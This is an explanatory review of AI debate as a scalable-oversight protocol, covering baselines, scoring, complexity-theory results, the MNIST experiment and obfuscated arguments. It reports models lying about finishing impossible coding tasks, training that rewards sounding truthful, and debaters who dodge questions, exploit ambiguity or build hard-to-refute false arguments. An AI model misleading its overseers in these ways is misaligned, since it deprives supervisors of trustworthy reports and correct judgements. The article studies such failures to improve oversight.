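# Whether AI debate protocols make language model answers more truthful and faithful

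## What a debate protocol is and how its answers are scored

AI debate is a procedure for checking the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two models argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train systems whose work people cannot assess unaided. Researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and the results vary a good deal between settings.

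*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a debate that illustrates the procedure. The question was who Teena is in a science-fiction story and what part she plays in the first two chapters. Debater A had to defend the answer that she joins her neighbour Eddie on a hike to look for uranium, and that they find nothing and have lunch. Debater B had to defend the answer that Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the hike. Both debaters could read the story, but the human judge saw only their arguments and the passages they chose to quote.

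In the first round, A quoted Eddie giving up the search ("We might as well call it a day, Teena"), while B quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive and presented this as part of the hike. In the second, A replied that the explanation comes from a dinner conversation after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B quoted more of Eddie's physics. By the third round, B was arguing instead that Teena's education runs through the whole story, so the timing hardly mattered. The judge correctly chose A with 85% confidence and cited the dinner conversation as a reason.

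B's passage was in the story, but B had moved it to the wrong scene, and one quotation was enough to expose that. The hope behind debate is that this holds generally, or as Irving and colleagues put it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false claim has to be consistent with the rest of the material, and an opponent who knows the material can look for inconsistencies.

Whether the hope holds is an empirical question and depends on the opponent. In another debate that Khan and colleagues print, two aliens explain their business on Earth, and the debaters disagree about which of them said what. The debater with the right answer kept repeating the same quotation and never produced the lines that show who is speaking, which would have refuted the other side. The judge leaned towards the wrong answer, at 55%. How much truth helps a persuader who faces no opponent is also uncertain.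 *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a smaller advantage for true claims when language models did the persuading than when humans did.

### Work that supervisors cannot check

Developers train current models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful rather than be truthful. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading code whether it will run.

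Debate is unnecessary when a machine can check the answer, as it sometimes can. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 runs to about 60,000 pages, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as practically unreadable. Mathematicians could still confirm it because it was written for Lean, a program that verifies each step. Checking is harder for what *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. These tasks lack clear criteria and people misjudge them systematically, so human approval is poor evidence that an answer is correct. Supervisors can't rely on a model's own account of its work either. The same paper reports that GPT-5.5, when given impossible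 coding tasks, lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a supervisor can reward the right behaviour in a system whose work exceeds the supervisor's ability to judge it. Debate is one proposed solution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as using a second, equally superhuman system to point out the flaws in the first one's output, so that the human has the easier job of following a dispute.

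### Four meanings of a better answer

A report that debate gives better answers may refer to judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict is correct, or to answer accuracy, which is how often the model's proposed answer is correct regardless of the verdict. Judge accuracy can improve while answer accuracy stays the same. If a critic's objection leads the judge to reject a model's wrong solution, for example, the verdict is now correct but the solution is still wrong. An answer is truthful in the plainest sense if it matches the facts, so higher answer accuracy means the model's answers are more often truthful.

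A model is honest when it states what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that separates honesty from accuracy, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Many debate protocols aim for an honest outcome, yet they instruct one debater to defend an answer it may well believe is false.

The fourth meaning is faithfulness, which has two senses. When applied to a model's stated reasoning, it means that the reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A common test uses a planted hint. In one version, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the experimenter records a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks again after adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model didn't choose. If the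 model switches to C and its written steps never mention the professor, they have apparently left out what caused the switch. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the inference that such reasoning is unfaithful. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that mentioning the hint does not prove it had any influence.

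In the second sense, an explanation or summary is faithful if the source supports it. B's account of Teena was unfaithful in this sense because the story does not put the lesson on the hike. A judge with access to the right passage can detect that. Faithfulness in the first sense is much harder to achieve through debate, because a debater with an assigned side argues for an answer that someone else picked, and its arguments may have nothing to do with how it would have answered on its own.

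### What to compare a debate with

To interpret a judge accuracy of 75%, we need to know how accurate the same judge would be without debate. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers without hearing any arguments. Debate helps the judge only if it raises accuracy above this baseline.

The other standard baseline is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. The consultant can leave out evidence against its answer, and there is no opponent with a reason to supply it. In an example from Khan and colleagues, the consultant had to argue that a stranger in a story, Haron Gorka, was using a fake name, when the right answer was that he was an interstellar visitor. The judge suspected the truth and asked about it, but the consultant never quoted the passage in which Gorka's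 party describe "visiting every habitable star system", and the judge ended up leaning towards the wrong answer.

Consultancy comes in two forms. In assigned consultancy the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. In open consultancy the consultant defends the answer that it thinks correct. The choice makes a large difference to the numbers. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and *r* the chance that the judge rejects a wrong one. Then

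judge accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

A judge who always believes the consultant has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so the judge's accuracy equals *q*. Accuracy is then 50% in assigned consultancy, and 80% in open consultancy if the consultant is right 80% of the time. A debate with 75% judge accuracy is 25 points above the first baseline and 5 points below the second, even though the judge behaves the same way in both.

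| Judge | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy, consultant right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 50% | 80% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers, rejects 40% of wrong ones | 65% | 80% |

The second row shows that scores in open consultancy can also hide a judge's discernment. A judge with some discernment scores no better than the gullible one because it rejects as many right answers as wrong ones.

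Michael and colleagues used the coin flip to model a worst case of RLHF, in which a model actively argues for falsehoods, and to start the judge at even odds, as in a debate. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that the open form is the stronger and more informative baseline, because a consultant trained to be convincing, even one with bad intentions, will choose the true answer whenever that answer is easier to make convincing. A researcher replied under the post that this assumes too much, since a non-expert might find a case that √3 is rational just as plausible as a case that it is irrational, and only a direct comparison would distinguish them.

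Both worries are legitimate, but one concerns a model that is sometimes mistaken and the other a model that sets out to deceive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used both open and assigned consultancy. Their open consultants picked the right answer on 88%, 84% and 71% of questions in three groups of tasks, so a judge who always deferred to them would have scored the same. They concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Beating it alone is therefore only weak evidence that debate helps.

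*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds a useful variant called double consultancy, in which the judge sees two opposing one-sided cases together. Neither side answers the other, so any advantage debate still has over double consultancy must come from refutation.

Some researchers change the score instead of the baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they take the F1 score, which combines the share of such verdicts that are right with the share of the true cases that the judge finds, and then average the two. On the open-consultancy figures above, the gullible judge scores 0.44 and the discerning one 0.66, although their accuracies are equal. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a measure of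 what a protocol rewards, the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing a model argue for that. If these are 90% and 60%, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.41, so a model scores higher by arguing for the truth. If the judge believes every argument, the difference is zero, and training a model on that judge's verdicts does not favor the truth.

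### Design choices and datasets

Debates also vary in how the debaters get their sides. Experimenters usually assign them. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, defends this by comparison with a criminal trial, arguing that nobody should assume a model allowed to choose will pick the side the evidence best supports. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. In the proposer-critic debate of Elasky and colleagues, one model writes a solution and a second may agree or disagree with it. That format suits programming, where there is no ready-made pair of answers to assign.

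Turns may be simultaneous, so that neither debater sees the other's speech for the current round, or sequential, which gives the second speaker the last word. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by alternating replies. They released each pair of speeches only after both were submitted, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which debater was dishonest.

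Debates often have a fixed length of three rounds. Khan and colleagues also capped each transcript at 900 words, so that debate could not do better merely by giving the judge more information. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, but deducted points for each extra round. A judge who continued *t* times and ended by assigning probability *p* to the right answer scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. A judge who was 85% confident in the right answer therefore had to reach about 88% after one more round to offset the penalty.

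A debate protocol can hide evidence from the judge or show it. Hiding a text creates an information gap, which is an easy way to make the judge weaker than the debaters. Bowman observes that the gap shrinks as the debate goes on, since debaters who keep quoting will eventually have quoted the whole story. Hiding the text also makes results harder to interpret, because a judge may do better just because the debaters quoted the right passage, without getting any better at weighing arguments. When everyone sees the whole problem, the debaters' advantage has to come from skill.

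A few datasets recur in these experiments:

- QuALITY: multiple-choice questions about stories that take some 20 to 45 minutes to read, usually with the story hidden from the judge.
- MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, a lot of them at college level.
- GSM8K: grade-school word problems in arithmetic.
- MATH: harder problems from school mathematics competitions.
- CodeContests+: competitive-programming problems with improved test cases, which let fewer wrong programs pass.
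- ARC-AGI: puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and must reproduce the output grid exactly; ARC-AGI-2 is a harder second edition.
- LiveCodeBench: programming problems that its maintainers keep collecting from contest sites, so that the newest ones postdate a model's training.

### Judged debate, group discussion and training

Many papers use the word "debate" for a procedure without a judge, in which several models exchange answers, revise them, and then vote or converge. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* distinguishes models that settle on an answer from models that try to convince someone. "Group discussion" is a clearer name for the first. It has no weaker party whose judgement needs help, so its successes and failures provide little evidence about oversight.

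Judged debate also has two uses. A user can run a debate to get an answer, reading the arguments and acting on the verdict, or a developer can use the verdict as a reward in training. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge model decides whether the original solution by a proposer named Alice is correct, and a critic named Bob wins if the judge decides it is not. In RLAIF, the counterpart of RLHF, a model supplies the reward. Irving and colleagues intended debate for training, after which a model can answer without one. In everyday use, one person then decides whether to accept one model's answer, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that this has the structure of consultancy.

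The judge's mistakes also have different consequences in the two uses. Someone who wants an answer is harmed about equally by a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection. In training, as Elasky and colleagues argue, accepting a flawed solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns a reward, while rejecting a good one only withholds a deserved reward. Most experiments so far have prompted already trained models to debate and measured the judge's performance. Kenton and colleagues, who used this approach, call it a proxy because the theory predicts accurate supervision only once training on the judge's verdicts has converged.

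## Debate as a zero-sum game, and when honest answers win it

The prediction that training on debates leads to accurate supervision comes from treating debate as a game. Irving and colleagues define it in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
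5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Only one debater can win, so the game is zero-sum, and whatever helps one side hurts the other by the same amount. Irving and colleagues deliberately kept it zero-sum because, if the judge could reward both debaters for seeming honest, the debaters could collude on lies that fit together.

In this game, unlike in most experiments, the debaters choose their own answers, so a debater that expects a false answer to lose has a reason to give the true one. The prediction therefore concerns the game's Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so they hope that at every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

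### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. This exchange leaves out the beaches, the weather and everything else that bears on the choice. All the possible points and replies form a tree that branches at every turn and is too large for anyone to read in full.

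The judge sees only one path through that tree, but skilled opponents chose every step. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. If Bob had no answer to the passport problem, he would have lost there. When both sides play optimally, the end of the path shows how the best case for each answer holds up. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end and infer who played better.

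Two conventions make this work. First, a debater who abandons a line of argument loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. Second, the debate ends when one side thinks no further statement would change the judge's mind, which may be well after the judge feels sure. For example, a judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and then sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

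A single path through the tree of possible debates is not reliable evidence about the whole tree if a player misses its best reply, as the honest debater did in the dispute about the two aliens.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues make the argument precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, *n*. For a question of length 100, a program that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, while one that tries every string of 100 binary digits needs about 10³⁰, too many to run in practice. P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve alone.

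When one debater offers an argument, the judge can check a proposed solution instead of having to find one. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but if Alice names such a group, the judge only has to check 44,850 pairs. Problems whose proposed solutions a polynomial-time judge can check make up the class NP. Whether NP contains problems outside P is still an open problem.

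Suppose Alice claims instead that the largest such group has exactly 300 members. She can name 300 people, but there is no known short proof that no group of 301 exists. Adding Bob solves this, because he wins if he can name a larger group. Alice's claim is true if she can name a group for which the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies.

Longer debates keep alternating between "there is a move" and "for every reply". Take this statement, in which each letter stands for true or false:

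There is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* with (*x* or *y*) and (*z* ≠ *y*).

Alice picks *x*, Bob picks *y*, Alice picks *z*, and she wins if the part after "with" is true. She should open with *x* = true, which secures the first bracket whatever Bob does, and then set *z* to the opposite of Bob's *y*. If she opened with *x* = false, Bob would choose *y* = false and win. Since Alice can win against every reply, the statement is true. The order of turns matters because if she had to fix *z* before Bob chose *y*, he would copy her *z* and the second bracket would fail. This game has eight possible endings, and the judge evaluates only the one the players reach. With 100 letters there would be about 10³⁰ endings, and the judge would still evaluate only one.

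| What the judge hears | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The judge computes the answer | P |
| One argument | There is an *x* | NP |
| An argument and a reply | There is an *x* such that for every *y* | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | There is, for every, there is, and so on | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Even with a small memory, a computation can run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, too many for any judge to replay. In a debate, Alice states the result and what the memory held halfway through. Bob says which half contains a mistake, Alice states what the memory held in the middle of that half, and they continue. After 100 such exchanges they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Debate can therefore settle every problem in PSPACE.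 It can't settle any others, because a computer can work through the possible debates one at a time, reusing the same memory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that such debates can certify as exactly those in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving with prime numbers. There are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice says there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice now has to split her three, and says that two lie from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two. She puts one at 8 or 9 and the other at 10 or 11, and Bob disputes the first. Alice has to say that 9 is prime, and the judge, who until now has only had to add small numbers, finds that 9 is 3 × 3. However Alice splits a count that is too high, at least one of the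 parts must also be too high, so Bob always has something to dispute. For numbers up to 2ⁿ the debate takes *n* challenges.

The example also shows how much the theorem assumes. Bob has to know the true count in every interval to dispute the right one. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. It does not cover debaters with limited computing power, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. It also assumes that the judge, who may be weak, never makes an error. The halving method also needs each step to be deterministic. If the computation simulates something random, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable.

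Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues go further and doubt that computing power is the right model of an AI system's advantage over people. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of such problems, so a system that seems superhuman has more likely learned something about the world that people have not. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a judge can reach a correct verdict without being able to find or even read the full reason for an answer. It does not estimate how well a person follows a dispute in English.

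### The MNIST experiment

The 2018 paper includes one experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw an image that the judge could not see. One named the true digit and the other named a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke at a time until the judge had seen four or six. The judge, a neural network, then decided which claim fitted the pixels better.

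Irving and colleagues trained this judge before the games to recognise digits from randomly chosen nonzero pixels, then kept it fixed. The players were untrained and chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many continuations of a game before each move. The search tried 10,000 continuations per move and used the judge to score them.

| Pixels shown | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar free to change its claim | Honest player wins, liar commits to one digit |
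|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns average over who moves first. With commitment, the players played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar got credit for the image if it won any of them. The honest player therefore had to win all nine games to get credit for an image, yet it still did far better than without commitment. An honest player who knows which digit the liar has claimed can choose pixels that count against that digit, whereas without commitment the same few pixels have to rule out all nine.

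The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which prevented an honest player from refuting an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 needs ink.

The experiment shows that two opposing players can pick evidence that helps a judge who sees very little. Random pixels are a weak baseline, though, since a single honest player choosing all six would presumably beat them too. The game also removes most of what makes lying possible in language, because a pixel cannot be false, ambiguous or quoted out of context, and the judge does not have to interpret it. And the players could query the judge thousands of times before each move, which nobody can do with a human judge.

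Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated in natural language whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. In their example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob's claim now implies a colour for particular pixels, and revealing one of them could disprove it. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult in informal play, but they ran no formal trial.

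### When the truth takes too long to show

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which they could prove when truth wins. Their debate environment consists of the things that a designer generally cannot change:

- the possible worlds, and how probable each one is
- the possible questions and answers
- a measure of how far an answer is from the truth
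- the experiments that a judge can run to check a fact

A debate game adds rules that the designer can choose, such as which arguments are allowed, when to stop and how to reward the debaters. The debaters see the true world, answer simultaneously and then argue in turn. The judge runs one experiment and divides a zero-sum reward between them, and the answer from the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome. The debate error is the distance between that outcome and the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always brings the error to zero.

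They then study a simple case modelled on the pixel game, which they call feature debate. A world is a list of features, each argument reveals the value of one feature, and in *N* rounds each debater makes *N* arguments. The judge knows how common each feature is and updates correctly on what the debaters reveal, but ignores the fact that they chose what to reveal. If the judge ends with belief *b* and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, debater 1 receives

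|*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|

and debater 2 receives the negative of that. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

Suppose the question is whether features 1 and 2 are both present, and each is independently present in 10% of worlds. The judge starts with a 1% belief that both are present. In a world where they are, the true answer is 1. In a two-round debate, the honest debater reveals one feature per round, and the judge's belief rises to 10% and then to 100%. Against an opponent who answered 0, the honest debater receives |1 − 0| − |1 − 1| = 1, the highest possible payoff.

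With only one round, the honest debater reveals one of the two features and the opponent reveals something irrelevant. The judge's belief ends at 10%, so the honest debater receives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and loses. The best answer to give is now 0.1, and the debate error is 0.9.

The outcome depends on whether a single debater has enough turns to reveal every feature the answer depends on. Kovařík and Carey prove that *N* rounds are always enough if the answer depends on at most *N* features. If it depends on one more, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum.

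This kind of failure can be hard to notice in an average score. In the one-round debate above, the honest debater wins in the 99% of worlds where either feature is missing, because they only have to reveal the missing one. The debate always fails in the remaining 1%, where the true answer is yes. For other questions, a debate that is too short produces errors in all worlds. If the question is whether an odd number of features is present, and each is as likely to be present as absent, the judge's belief stays at 50% until the last feature is revealed. A debate that is one round too short then has an expected error of 1/2.

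This differs from the PSPACE result, in which short debates settle enormous questions, because feature debate does not allow summaries. An honest debater that can reveal only one feature at a time needs 1,024 turns to settle whether an odd number of 1,024 features is present. If Alice can instead state whether each half contains an odd number of present features, and Bob can choose which half to dispute, repeating this ten times narrows the dispute to a single feature. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims, which commit a debater to something its opponent can later test, are probably critical to the success of debate.

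The number of rounds can also decide a debate that consists of adding up pros and cons. Kovařík and Carey measure independent pieces of evidence by how far each one moves the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of yes and no. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and ten facts each add 1 in favour of yes while two each subtract 3. Together they give +4, or a 98% probability of yes. But after two rounds the judge has heard only the two strongest facts on each side, which give 2 − 6 = −4, or about 2%. Yes becomes the more likely answer only in the seventh round. A short debate therefore puts an answer supported by many facts of modest weight at a disadvantage against one supported by a few strong ones.

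A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a fact that would refute the true answer unless a second, unlikely fact also holds. The honest debater then has to use a turn to show that it does. In harder versions, answering each such objection takes the honest debater several turns.

Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speaking order to check for these problems. If this changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. The MNIST results fit this. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second, a gap of 17.4 points. When the liar had to commit, the honest player won 83.8% and 86.7% of the time, a gap of 2.9 points.

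### Rules that reward the side with more evidence

The judge in feature debate weighs whatever evidence the debaters choose to reveal. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, ask how much better a judge can do by announcing in advance a rule for picking the winner. Their debaters know the truth and care only about winning. The judge can verify every argument, so the debaters cannot make false ones, and the true state of the world limits what each side can argue.

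In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have coincided with higher or lower productivity, and one economist argues each side. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician does not know which side has the 32 and has time to check only four examples from each economist. Both economists can supply four good examples, so checking them does not show which side has more support.

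The politician can still exploit the difference in choice between an economist who can pick four examples from 32, in 35,960 ways, and one who can pick four from 8, in only 70. A rule such as preferring countries with seven-letter names would have nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples would find it easier to satisfy.

Heckett and Conitzer's own rule does this systematically. The politician highlights about 0.45% of all possible sets of four at random, separately for each economist, and publishes the list. A highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one, and the politician flips a coin beforehand to decide the winner for each pair of highlighted sets. The economist with 32 examples will have about 162 highlighted sets to choose from, while the other will usually have none. If the other has one or two, some of the 162 will almost certainly beat them. The politician picks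 the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

This rule requires each economist to know what the other could submit. If they don't, the politician can publish a random ranking of all the possible sets and let the higher-ranked submission win. The wrong economist then wins only if they happen to hold the top-ranked available set, which has a probability of 70 in 36,030, or about 0.2%.

More generally, suppose the side that should win has at least *m* available arguments and the other side has at most *n*. When the debaters know each other's options, the best rule's error falls faster than one over any polynomial in *m*/*n*. When they don't, the ranking rule keeps the error to at most *n*/(*m* + *n*), and Heckett and Conitzer construct cases where no rule gets below *n*/(2*m*). They also prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete.

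These strong guarantees depend on the right side having more arguments that pass the judge's check. In the wage example that is true by definition, since the question is which side has more examples. On other questions, a wrong answer may have many accurate but misleading facts in its favour, and the same rule would reward it. The rule is also unwieldy, because written out in full it is a table of roughly 65 million rows by 65 million columns, and the debaters have to work out their best response to it.

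Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, represents the advantage of truth with a number, λ. Each piece of evidence for a false answer raises that answer's score with the judge by 1, while evidence for the true answer raises its score by 1 + λ. Two debaters choose between two answers, one after the other, and the judge must accept any answer they agree on. If λ is positive and the debate is long enough, a first debater who lied would lose to a second who told the truth, so both give the true answer even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Both give the false answer if λ is negative, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be right.

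The model thus assumes the advantage that Irving and colleagues hoped for and works out its consequences, which can change with the number of debaters. With three debaters and a small λ, the answer with two supporters wins whether or not it is true. Debaters who slightly prefer to mislead the judge then all give the false answer, whereas two such debaters would tell the truth.

### Players who fall short of optimal play

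All of these results describe debaters who play optimally, which trained models will not do. In practice, the outcome depends on how debaters behave near an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope they will be nearly honest there, but call this hope "far from a solid argument". Kovařík and Carey expect that a stronger debater will sometimes win while arguing the wrong side. They also expect a losing debater to complicate the dispute on purpose, as Go players do, because a more chaotic game gives it a better chance of winning.

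Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium or to stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues know of no guarantee.

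Lechner and colleagues study debaters who do not know which arguments the judge will accept and have to learn this from the verdicts. Such debaters may fail to find a winning strategy for the true answer even when one exists. In some of the constructed cases, opposed debaters cannot learn to give true answers, while cooperating debaters learn to after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperation is still not a safe replacement, because these cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and a supervisor who could count on that would have less need for a debate.

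Their results on a fallible judge are more worrying. For any constant *d* above 1, they construct a problem on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, *k* wrong labels add little more than *k* mistakes in the long run. Even if the judge rarely errs, the debaters could therefore be wrong far more often than the judge. These are worst cases, and debaters may do better on natural questions.

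Debaters' limited computing power causes a separate problem even when the judge is perfect. Bob could dispute the right interval of primes because he knew every count, but a real debater may face a false argument that takes little computation to produce and more than the debater has to refute.

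## Arguments too costly to check, and protocols built to handle them

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into such arguments in experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, described in *Writeup*, in which people stood in for the models. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the problem argued for different answers, and a judge who did not understand it had to choose. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, because it thought honesty should have a clear advantage, not just a statistical edge.

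Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. The team therefore introduced stricter rules that required each debater to break its argument into a few short claims. The opponent objected to some of these claims, and the next round dealt with only one objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

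### Why the team added cross-examination

The stricter rules gave dishonest debaters a new way to mislead, because short claims are often ambiguous. Suppose Alice says that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, Alice's second count is right but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong. Bob has to dispute either the addition or the count, and Alice can then choose the meaning that makes his objection wrong. The physics debaters did the same with phrases such as "the iceberg's displacement", which may or may not include the air inside the ice.

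Cross-examination removes this freedom. Bob questions a copy of Alice from the moment she made the claim, so the copy does not know what he will dispute. If the copies answer consistently, Bob knows which part of the argument is false, and if they contradict each other, he can show the judge. A developer can create such a copy of a language model by deleting the later messages from its input. Human debaters instead agreed to replay the debate from the earlier point if an answer came as a surprise.

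In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle problems in NEXP, not just PSPACE. NEXP includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. This again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The practical evidence consists of several examples in which the team found the method promising.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination works against a debater who shifts position, but it does not help if Alice sticks to her argument and neither debater knows where it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is too long to search for its few bad steps.

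Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, the conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one is wrong. If Bob picks a step at random for the judge to check, he finds the flaw 1% of the time, so Alice wins 99% of these debates with a false conclusion. Repeatedly halving the argument does not help, because Bob has only about a 1% chance of guessing the right half all seven or so times. He would need roughly 300 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, three times as many as it takes to check every step.

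The judge cannot distrust all long arguments, because true conclusions sometimes need them. Whether a long argument is sound or flawed, one debater says every step is right and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. On any single step, one debater is 100% confident that it is right and the other is 99% confident. Barnes and Christiano found that judges of their honest arguments would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was unreasonable to expect.

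Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks any statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can split each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. Seven rounds of splitting give 128 claims, of which only one is false.

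In the informal version, Alice similarly picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She asserts it, argues that it supports her answer, and repeats the procedure. Barnes and Christiano report that they could build such arguments, apparently indistinguishable from honest ones, for all the physics questions they had been studying.

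The problem also arose unintentionally. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate in which Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that one pipe squirts further, and she could not find the mistake in that argument.

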